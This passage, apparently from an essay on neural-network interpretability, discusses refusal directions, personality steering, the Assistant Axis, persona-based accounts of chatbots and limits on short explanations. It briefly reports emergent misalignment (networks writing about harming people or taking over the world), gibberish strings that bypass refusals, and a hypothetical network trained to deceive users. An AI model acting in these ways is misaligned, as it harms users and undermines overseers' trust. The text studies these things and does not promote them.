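*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how one direction could have seemed sufficient. Earlier work had mostly looked at harmful requests, but chatbots also refuse when a question lacks information or asks for something they can't do. Joad and colleagues found a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs of directions were about 60 degrees apart (a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6).

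Yet pushing a network along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often it refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests both rose, at similar rates. The directions differed mainly in *how* they made the network refuse, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or changing the subject. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a core of features that most kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features for particular styles and topics.

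Removing a direction had a different effect from adding one. Without the direction for safety refusals, the networks almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. The single direction therefore accounts well for one way to make a network refuse more, but not for everything that makes it refuse.

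*Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and others, who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and a separate one for refusing it. When someone tricks a network into answering, the network may still represent the request as harmful. A developer who measured only the refusal direction couldn't tell this case from one where the network didn't represent the request as harmful, and the two faults probably need different repairs.

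A direction found in English does not always carry over to other languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the refusal direction for Belarusian was close to the English one, while the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language, was almost exactly perpendicular to it. Some of that difference may come from where the researchers measured, because the Bashkir signal was strongest several layers later than the English one.

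The refusal direction mainly gives the power to intervene, which is only one of the abilities that make up understanding. It allows some "what if" predictions, such as that strengthening it will produce more refusals, but no one can use it to predict which new requests a network will refuse without running the network. It also explains little about why a network refuses. Joad and colleagues read the activations just before the reply begins, and they point out that the response may already be settled by then. If it is, finding the refusal direction active tells us little more than that the network was about to refuse.

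### Directions for character traits

Frising and Balcells (2025) applied the same technique to personality in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a standard personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They then had the network answer other questions in character, recorded its activations, and looked for the direction that best predicted the scores for each trait.

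The directions worked well for detecting traits. They cleanly separated adjectives that suggest a trait from adjectives that suggest its opposite, although the researchers hadn't used those adjectives to find the directions. They were less reliable for steering the network. Pushing it towards extraversion had the expected effect when it had to choose five statements about itself out of ten, but in open-ended writing the effect was weak, and other information in the prompt could easily override it.

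Traits may be less separate than the questionnaire suggests. Frising and Balcells found five directions at nearly right angles, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a later study in which the Big Five directions depended on one another, so steering one trait could change the others. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering strengthened most traits steadily, but "self-interested", which conflicts with safety training, resisted even strong steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a way to predict some failures. If the differences between individual pairs of prompts point in many directions, their average represents them poorly, and steering with it tends not to work.

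The most thorough study of this kind is Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open networks answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the network, accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. The main dimension was almost the same in all three networks. It ran from consultants and reviewers at one end to bards and ghosts at the other, and the networks' default persona, the helpful Assistant, was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over the roles.

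When researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant end of this single axis and told it that it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing further made some networks write mystical prose. In simulated conversations, the networks stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77.

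Lu and colleagues then kept the activations from drifting too far. If $\tau$ is the lowest position they allow, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

The method raises any activation that scores below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With this limit on several layers, two networks gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a dangerous character, and scored about as well as before on tests of general ability.

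The axis predicts harm only moderately well. In Qwen, a network's position after one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next, so it accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that rate. One reason is that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant. The dimensions that distinguish roles also account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations on ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest mostly concerns the content and grammar of the reply, which an account of personality doesn't have to explain.

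### Predicting a network from its task

Researchers can also ask what a network ought to learn, given its task, without examining its activations. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to in-context learning, a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

One of the experiments uses $D$ imaginary urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. Every training sequence consists of balls from a single urn, and a small transformer learns to predict the next ball. Two strategies are sensible for this task. The memorising predictor, $M$, uses the mixtures of the $D$ urns to work out which urn the balls are probably coming from. The generalising predictor, $G$, treats any mixture as possible and relies on the colours so far.

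For concreteness, take two urns, one with 80 percent red balls and one with 20 percent, where the rest are blue. The sequence so far is red, red, blue. The first urn is four times as likely as the second to produce it, so $M$ gives the next ball a chance of being red of

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

$G$ adds one to the count of each colour and gets $(2+1)/(3+2) = 0.60$. A network's prediction shows which strategy it resembles more.

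Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the network's output will be a weighted average of the two:

$$\sigma(\eta)\,M + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\eta)\bigr)\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $\eta$ into a weight between 0 and 1. If $\eta$ is 0, both predictors have equal weight and the result in the example is 0.64. If $\eta$ is 2, $M$ has 88 percent of the weight and the result is 0.67.

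The two parts of $\eta$ weigh fit against complexity. $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L(D)$ is how much better $M$ predicts the training data than $G$ does. The term $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ penalises $M$'s extra complexity by comparing the two predictors' Kolmogorov complexities after raising each to the power $\beta$. The estimate of each complexity is the smallest file size obtained by compressing the predictor's code and data with ordinary file compressors. $M$ must store every urn, so its file grows with $D$.

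The formula is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a preference, here for simple strategies, and revises it as evidence comes in. It explains a puzzling earlier observation that some networks first learn to handle urns they have never seen and then lose the ability as training goes on. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, so the network behaves like $G$. Evidence for $M$ builds up with each step, and the switch comes when it exactly balances the penalty, at $\eta = 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so doubling the penalty alone would make the switch take four times as long. With more urns $M$ becomes more complex, so the switch should come later, and the delay should grow faster than the number of urns. The networks behaved this way, except that the last two switches observed strayed from the predicted times.

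The formula doesn't use the network's weights. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ had to be fitted to the network's outputs, using networks from 11 training runs. The formula also predicted outputs for numbers of tasks and lengths of training that the researchers had left out of the fitting. They repeated this with other tasks and with networks of different sizes. The average $R^2$ was 0.97 when the network had to continue a linear relationship, and the formula agreed with the network 92 percent of the time when the network had to classify items. For the urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97.

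Someone who understands the formula can predict the network's outputs and what would have happened with more urns or longer training. They can also predict something about wider networks, because the penalty for complexity fell as the researchers widened the layers. A developer who wants the network to keep generalising can add urns or stop training early, but the formula doesn't help them edit a network that has already memorised the urns.

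Wurgaft and colleagues' account is at Marr's computational level. It explains why a strategy is advantageous, but not how the network carries it out. They believe the formula's predictive power supports its faithfulness. It does support faithfulness to the network's behaviour, but the network needn't contain two predictors and something that sets the balance between them. A single mechanism that changed gradually during training could produce the same outputs.

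The good fit also depends on a simple setting. Two strategies were enough here, whereas another much-studied task seems to involve four. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and they consider their measure of complexity crude. Most importantly, they knew exactly what the training data was and could write down the best way to predict it, which nobody can do for text from the internet. Accounts based on the task a model was trained on still apply to language models, but they give rough tendencies rather than nearly exact outputs. For example, McCoy and others correctly predicted that GPT-4 would count better when the answer was a common number.

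### A chatbot as a character

People constantly predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about neurons. Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This is how a person could predict the chess computer in the Game of Life by thinking about chess. Dennett contrasts it with the design stance, from which one expects an alarm clock to ring because that is what it is for, and the physical stance, which uses only the laws of physics. In Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict from the intentional stance really has beliefs, whatever is inside it.

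It is easy to say what a chess computer wants, but a language model can continue a villain's speech as readily as a saint's, so it is unclear whose beliefs and goals we should consider. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an answer that draws on several earlier writers. As a network learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some idea of what they think and want. Later training on conversations with users refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself, but that it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we would to a character in a novel.

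Marks and colleagues predict that training a network to give the output $y$ to the input $x$ will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say $y$ in reply to $x$. This fits a result known as emergent misalignment, in which networks trained to write insecure code began to produce text about harming people or taking over the world. Somebody who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways too. In a related case, a network that had learned to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the nineteenth century.

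The account also explains how to prevent the effect. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the network learns to write the same code without becoming generally malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The account helps answer the "what if" question of how changing the request would affect the network, while a reader wouldn't expect the change to matter so much from a list of training inputs and outputs.

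The same reasoning applies to how developers train a chatbot to keep its instructions secret. Marks and colleagues expect that training it to say it doesn't know the instructions would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so they recommend training it to say it can't share them.

This account doesn't list any components, but some of the best evidence for it comes from looking inside networks, which supports part of it. Researchers who studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found a feature that strongly controlled it and that also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The Assistant Axis exists even in networks that haven't been trained as chatbots, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

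### What would count against the character account

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against their account. The account would also have been less plausible if networks had represented the Assistant completely differently from other characters. Language models have shown plenty of strange behaviour that might qualify. Some have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's networks, worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, then told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse, which is unlike how a person or fictional character would respond.

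The reply is that the network was simulating a sensible Assistant but lacked the ability to do it well. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the correct temperature, and the character may still be meant to be human. Behaviour would count against the account only if it served some other purpose, as if an author were hiding coded messages in the dialogue.

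That may be true of the arithmetic, but it makes the account hard to refute, because observers can call almost any odd behaviour either characteristic or a fault. Someone who predicted a chatbot's answers from the Assistant's personality would have wrongly predicted how it compared 9.11 and 9.9. Each exception that needs its own explanation also adds to the account's description length. Most of the supporting results were already known when Marks and colleagues collected them in 2026, so correct predictions of new results would be more persuasive.

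Other failures are harder to describe as faults. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide its task, an innocent question about dice for heads or a very harmful request for tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the network continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. In many variations of the test, the version without chatbot training showed no such preference. The words belong to the user, so the Assistant's character shouldn't affect how the coin lands.

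Marks and colleagues don't think this settles much. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. They call the second possibility the "shoggoth" view, after a monster from horror fiction, because the network would be wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the opposite extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. They say they are unsure how complete their account is, and expect that much more of the later kind of training could make it less accurate.

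The account's usefulness also depends on the task. A developer can learn from it that rewarding dishonest answers is risky, and most people can follow the reasons it gives. It is much less useful for predicting whether a network will add two long numbers correctly, and almost useless for changing one fact the network has stored.

### Does control without a mechanism amount to understanding?

All of these accounts can give some understanding by Fleisher's definition, because they contain information about how changing one thing affects another. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports finding representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A comment on that work from Luo Lab at Stanford, *how emotions affect llms*, likens experiments of this kind to psychiatric monitoring and treatment. The comparison is apt,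 because psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. They know whom it tends to help and at what dose it becomes dangerous, which is more than a bare correlation.

A stricter critic would say that successful control doesn't even show *what* somebody is controlling. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue this mathematically. For a small push $v$, the change in the network's output is roughly $Jv$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each activation. If some other direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

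$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and infinitely many different directions steer the network equally well. The proof has a gap, because $J$ depends on the prompt, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another. So their experiments carry more weight. In two networks and for five traits, adding a random direction at right angles to a steering direction made little difference to the results.

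The most dramatic finding is less convincing. Two directions for sentiment in Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite ways, yet pushing the network along either one produced text that scored about the same. If the effects add up as the formula assumes and both pushes are equally strong, the part of the second direction at right angles to the first must have about one and a half times the first direction's effect. More plausibly, neither push changed the sentiment much.

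The 11 kinds of refusal support the critic's point better, because each direction clearly affected the refusal rate, and by almost the same amount. Someone who had found only one of these directions could have raised the number of refusals at will, but would have been wrong to call it *the* refusal mechanism. They would still have been right about what pushing along that direction does, and anyone who needs to know only that has no reason to wait until the other directions are found.

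Whether a simplified account is enough matters in practice when two mechanisms produce the same behaviour in every case tried so far. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is still deceived, although neither character lies.

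Both versions would give the same answers about the Olympics, but a developer should worry more about the first, because a character who lies about sport may lie about other things. Questions on other subjects might eventually reveal the difference. Looking inside the network might be quicker, and wouldn't require inspecting every component. If researchers had a reliable direction for lying, it should be active when Alice denies knowing the results and inactive when Bob does.

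## The argument that capable networks have no short explanation

Describing refusal as a direction in a network's activations explains one kind of behaviour, as does describing a chatbot as a character. Some researchers doubt that anyone will find a comparably short account of everything a capable network does, because its abilities depend on too much detail. If they are right, no such account exists, so better research methods won't find one.

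### From tic-tac-toe to Go

The best-known statement of this argument is Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They begin by noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand this code in an ordinary course. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

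One premise of the argument is that people need a compact description to understand something, or at least that nobody has yet managed without one. Queloz and Beckmann used the logic that has only one connective to show that compactness isn't sufficient, but Lillicrap and Kording claim only that it is necessary. They also set a high standard for a description of a trained network. It should let somebody write the code for a network that recognises images or plays Go, without training it.

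Another premise is that a capable network reflects a complicated world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so nobody can shorten them much. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that matches people has to learn similar information from its training data and store it in its weights.

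The remaining premise is that compressed approximations perform badly. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. In Go, if a game has about 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, there are $10^{1600}$ games to consider. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules for playing Go well as heavy-tailed, meaning that any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They conclude that no compact account of a trained, capable network can do what the network does.

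The number of possible Go games is weak evidence that skilled play has no short explanation. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps. Larger heaps allow more possible games, but one short rule gives perfect play at any size. Better evidence is that people have long tried to distil Go into books, largely without success.

Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. That is a small fraction of the roughly 60 million in AlexNet, the best-known early network of this kind. But 100,000 numbers are still far too many for a compact description, and people can't understand the smaller networks either.

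### A terabyte and a paragraph

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, makes a similar argument from file sizes. The weights of a leading network take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress the weights into so short an explanation. They add that doing so might mean the network could have been far smaller and more efficient. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved that problem ages ago.

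The size of a network's file is a poor guide to how complicated its behaviour is. If we replace each first-layer neuron in the six-weight distance network with a million copies and divide the weights leading out of them by a million, the file becomes a million times larger, but the network still computes the distance between two numbers. Training doesn't produce redundancy this neat, but the ImageNet networks show that trained networks can contain a lot of it.

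The claim that a short explanation would have allowed a smaller network is often right. One line of Python can replace a network that does clock arithmetic. But a short description may be too slow to use. Perfect play in Go can be described in one sentence: work through every possible continuation to the end and choose a move that guarantees the best result. No computer could finish this, so a program that has to answer within seconds must be much larger. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this by saying that nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position *instantaneously*. Hinton also assumes in his remark that people would have found any simple rules that exist, although no general method can find the shortest description of something.

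The size argument also counts against representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A direction for honesty is a few thousand numbers long and leaves out nearly all of the model's terabyte. They could fairly reply that the direction is only meant to explain honesty, but a researcher who explains one circuit can say the same.

### Simpler explanations are wrong somewhere

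Several researchers have tried to turn the argument into a theorem. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures both the network and its explanation by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. If $f$ is the network, $g$ the explanation and $c$ a constant, then

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ne g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

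This follows almost directly from the definition of $K$, and the proof doesn't need the constant. If $f$ and $g$ agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

The theorem doesn't limit how much shorter than the network an explanation can be. $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, and it is tiny for the distance network, which has millions of copied neurons. Nobody can calculate $K(f)$ for a chatbot, so nobody knows how much shorter than the weights an exact explanation could be.

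A single wrong answer may also be unimportant. If a network for addition modulo 113 gets one of the table's 12,769 entries wrong, an exact explanation needs about 20 more bits to record the mistake. The plain rule is therefore simpler than the network and, as the theorem requires, disagrees with it, but only on that one entry. Rao also concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The theorem doesn't support this by itself, because a nonzero error can still be negligible.

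Rao also argues that explanations get exponentially longer as a network takes more inputs. One way to approximate a smooth function is to divide the range of each input into steps and store the output for every combination in a table. With 10 steps and 100 inputs, the table has $10^{100}$ entries. This shows that a table of that size is always enough, but not that every explanation must be that long. A network that averages its 100 inputs is smooth, and "it takes the average" explains it exactly. The same network is a counterexample to Rao's claim that every explanation of a smooth function must have at least a certain error.

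### Four conditions that conflict

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) offer a proof that a network can't perform well in a complicated environment and also have an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful to its behaviour. They assume that an understandable explanation has to be short, rather than defining what people can understand.

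Suzuki and Wang give examples to show that any three of the conditions are easy to satisfy. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and complete explanation, but it is useless. A chatbot whose task is to repeat the user's words does so perfectly and is just as easy to explain, because the task is trivial. For a good chatbot in a complicated environment, the source code and weights are a complete explanation, but nobody can read them.

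Their inequality, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is a correct answer and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives $y$. A complete explanation of how the network responds to $x$ has length $\ell$, and the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$ has length $C(y \mid x)$. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the network or the question.

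The argument is similar to the one behind two-part codes. Someone with a complete explanation of the network can calculate the probability of every possible answer, and then needs only $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ more bits to identify the answer $y$. The explanation and these bits together form a program that prints $y$, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. If the answers are complicated and the network gives them high probability, the explanation has to be long.

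For an ordinary answer, though, the required explanation is quite short. A 200-word answer takes about 7,800 bits, assuming an average of 4.6 letters and a space per word, and 7 bits per character. $C(y \mid x)$ can't be much larger than that, because a program can always contain the answer itself. So even if the network is certain of its answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than 200 words. Suzuki and Wang correctly note that an explanation of the whole network must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one question, but this still sets the minimum for a whole chatbot by its most complicated single answer.

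The constant $c$ weakens the result further. In the proof, it is negative and includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. If people write explanations in English, that program has to be able to interpret English. Suppose it takes a million bits, which is far smaller than any modern language model. Then $c$ is -3 million bits or lower, which is enough to cancel an answer of about 76,000 words.

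A complicated environment is also not enough to make explanations long; the network must have learned the complicated information. If the task is to predict a thousand coin tosses, the results almost certainly have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible network gives each sequence a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so the first term is also 1,000, and "it treats every toss as fifty-fifty" is a complete explanation. By contrast, a network that recites 10,000 random digits from memory predicts every digit with certainty, so a complete explanation has to contain all of them, or about 33,000 bits.

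The same reasoning gives a much stronger result for many questions together. Suppose a network can correctly answer a million unrelated yes-or-no questions. Anybody could work out all million answers from one complete explanation of the network, so the explanation must contain about a million bits. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's claim about *complete* accounts of networks that store a lot of information about the world. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up completeness and explaining only what matters for a particular use.

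### Counting the whole package

An explanation can look short because its author has left part of it out. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, deals with explanations that must stand alone, meaning that someone can apply them to inputs, get outputs and check them without the original network. Besides the visible rule, such an explanation must include any decoder that turns the raw input into the rule's terms, a selector that determines where the rule applies, a list of exceptions, and anything else needed to check the result.

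The paper proves that an exact package of this kind can't be much shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour on a given finite set of inputs, because anyone could convert the package into such a program.

For concreteness, imagine a bank's network that has decided a million loan applications and approved half of them. Listing the decisions takes a million bits. Somebody finds a rule that compares a "financial stability" score with the size of the loan and agrees with the network on 98 percent of applications. The package might look like this:

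| Part of the package | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| The rule | 300 |
| Decoder: 40 weights that calculate the score from the application | 640 |
| Selector: a small flowchart for deciding which threshold applies | 2,000 |
| Exceptions: which 20,000 of the million decisions to reverse | 141,000 |
| **Total** | **about 144,000** |

The rule alone is over 3,000 times shorter than the list of decisions, but the package is only seven times shorter. If the 20,000 exceptions all had one cause, such as a fault affecting applications from one branch, perhaps 100 bits could replace the list of exceptions, and the package would shrink to about 3,000 bits. The paper likewise concludes that approximate and local explanations help only if the exceptions, the selector and the decoder are also simple.

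The decoder could also be the largest part of the package. If the score is a feature in the tenth layer of the network, calculating it requires the first ten layers, which could easily take more than a million bits to describe. The package would then be longer than the list of decisions. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* reports experiments on a variety of models in which explanations were much longer once their omitted parts were counted.

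This is a good standard for claims that a short explanation could replace the network. It matters less to someone who still has the network and wants to understand it, because they can run the network to find the exceptions and use its layers to calculate the score, without reading either. But they should then say that the rule is short *given* the network. Someone with only the rule will be wrong about one application in fifty.

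### Explanations that are only mostly right

All these theorems apply to exact explanations. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* points out that explanations can be much shorter if some errors are acceptable. Its explanations are small sets of facts about an input that are enough to settle the decision. One fact may be enough if a 1 percent error is acceptable, while an explanation without errors generally needs many more. Suppose a network approves applicants who have a job and answer yes to at least 38 of 100 other questions. If the other answers are as random as coin tosses, having a job predicts approval 99.4 percent of the time. To guarantee approval, the explanation has to list the job and 38 of the yes answers.

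But approximation helps only where there is a pattern. For a table of a million coin tosses, a description that gets 90 percent of the entries right still needs at least 531,000 bits, and one of 1,000 bits can't get more than roughly 52 percent right. The premise that compressed approximations perform badly therefore holds for unrelated facts but not for rules with a few exceptions. A capable network presumably contains both, and nobody knows in what proportion.

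*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives some evidence against a heavy tail, at least for image networks. Its method explains a behaviour with small sets of concepts that people can recognise. The method produced thousands of possible explanations for each image, but for most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer covered all the images. Explanations with one or two concepts also tended to cover more images than longer ones.

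We would not expect that if every behaviour were like Go. But the study took one behaviour at a time, so a full explanation of a whole network could still be very long. Applying these explanations also requires someone to recognise the concepts in a picture, which is the hard part of an image network's task. Under the ICML paper's accounting, that ability counts as part of the decoder.

Whether an approximate explanation is good enough depends on which cases it gets wrong, since the rare ones may be the most dangerous.

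### Stored facts and the procedure that uses them

The premise that the world is complicated shows that a network has to contain a lot of information, but not that it uses this information in a complicated way. In a telephone directory with 100,000 names and seven-digit numbers, the numbers take about 2.3 million bits, and nobody can compress them much. But the procedure for looking up a name is simple. You open the directory in the middle, see which half the name is in, and repeat with that half. This finds any name in at most 17 steps.

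A person who knows that procedure understands how the directory works without knowing any of the numbers. They can predict the effect of swapping two entries, and they know how to correct a wrong number. Likewise, a short account could explain how a network retrieves and combines facts about objects without including the facts themselves, such as those about balloons. The account would fail Lillicrap and Kording's test, since nobody could build a working network from it without the facts. That test of understanding seems too strict, because it would also require a person to memorise every number in the directory to understand how the directory works.

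Researchers still have to find out whether a given network separates facts from procedures. The separation may not be clean, since changing one part of a network sometimes alters a fact that seemed to be stored in another. Some abilities may not divide into facts and procedures at all. The program that beat Go champions searched through possible moves, and Lillicrap and Kording count that search among the parts people understand. But its network for judging positions doesn't look much like a list of facts, and nobody has found a short procedure for what it does.

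Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. This could be true of the Go network without contradicting Lillicrap and Kording, because an explanation can exist and still be very long.

### Long overall, short where it is consulted

People understand many things without a compact description of the whole. Medicine fills libraries, but a doctor needs only a small part of it to treat a broken wrist. An account of a network could work the same way if each question required only a few pages of it. In support of this, Rao proves that, at any given length, the best explanation for the neighbourhood of one input is never less accurate there than the best explanation for all inputs, because it has fewer cases to get right.

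AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) discusses a method that divides a network's weights into simple components, so that as few as possible matter for any one input. The aim is to minimise the length of the description a person needs for that input, though the full list of components may still be about as long as the network.

A simplified account of a network works only if few parts matter at a time. The test of 23 open networks by inneratom-ai is discouraging, because even the largest Gemma 3 network needed about a fifth of its neurons for each token. But neurons may be the wrong thing to count, since many of them could belong to a few larger components. The parts also have to be largely independent. A doctor can treat a wrist without thinking about the kidneys, but if every component of a network changed the meaning of every other, understanding one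 would require understanding them all.

Another approach is to have an AI system write the short part on request. Huang, Choi and colleagues trained an assistant with two halves. An encoder reduces a network's activations to a sparse list of concepts, and a decoder reads the list and answers a question about the network in ordinary language. The training rewards answers that correctly predict the network's behaviour. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* defends this approach on the grounds that people can inspect sparse lists, and suggests training such assistants to make claims that people can test.

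The person then reads only a short list, but the encoder that produced it is a trained network, which is no easier to understand than the one it explains. The full length of the explanation would include the encoder. Still, the person can test the list without understanding the encoder. If the list includes the applicant's postcode as something the network relies on, they can change the postcode and see whether the network's output changes.

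### Temperature and pressure

A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can predict a great deal about a gas despite its enormous number of molecules. People who hope for short accounts of brains and networks often cite this example. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison because gas molecules are identical, interchangeable, and soon lose any trace of what happened to them, while each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that may go back to the animal's birth.

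A network's parts don't have to be identical for it to have a short explanation, as long as they differ in a regular way. In the pizza network, for example, the neurons that double the angles respond at different angles, but together they approximate a single integral.

The point about memory is much stronger. A hard disk's temperature helps predict whether the disk will overheat, but not what files it contains. Two disks at the same temperature can contain completely different files, because the temperature is an average and the files depend on how each tiny region differs from its neighbours. Much of the information stored in a language model is probably like the files, since no small set of averages could include the capital of Mongolia, the plot of *Hamlet* and the boiling point of lead.

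Even so, temperature does explain something about the disk, and a short account of a network may explain something about it in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model of people's eye movements could be useful for predicting them. They object to the idea that such a model could do everything a brain does, but a model doesn't have to do that to explain something, just as the temperature of a gas doesn't have to give the position of each molecule.

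Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a comparison with weather forecasting, which fits neural networks better. Forecasters use computers to apply a short set of equations to measurements from a very large number of places, rather than following molecules or relying on a few averages. People can understand the equations, but there are too many measurements for anyone to take in, and they are out of date by the next day.

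### Studying how the network learned

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people should try to understand how a network came about instead of how it works after training. The network's code specifies its architecture, its training objective, and the learning rule that adjusts its weights, all of which fit into a few equations. Somebody who knows these can build variations on the network and use them for other problems, whereas somebody given only the trained weights could do little except run the network on its original task.

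Their main subject is the brain, and they want neuroscientists to make the same change. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, and only some of its 20,000 or so genes affect the brain. The rules by which a brain develops and learns may therefore be much simpler than the connections formed over a lifetime of experience.

The advice worked for the small networks that learned to predict balls drawn from urns, because Wurgaft and colleagues could describe the training data completely. For a large language model, the data is the part nobody can summarise, which Lillicrap and Kording accept. They say that a person who heard the contents of every training image read out still wouldn't meaningfully understand the whole collection.

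Knowing the training code is also not enough to know what a particular network learned. Nobody could have predicted from the code which of Yip and colleagues' clock-arithmetic networks would depart from the usual pattern of matching dials. Similarly, the training code might explain why a bank's network became good at predicting who repays loans, but the reason it refused a particular applicant depends on its weights.

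## How much a person can take in

Even a correct explanation of a network may be no use to the person reading it. It may have more parts than they can keep in mind, or depend on a concept they don't have. They may also be sure they understand it when they don't. These problems need different remedies. Taking notes helps a reader keep track of many parts, but it won't supply a missing concept, and a reader who wrongly thinks they understand will see no need for notes.

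### Rules for feeding aliens

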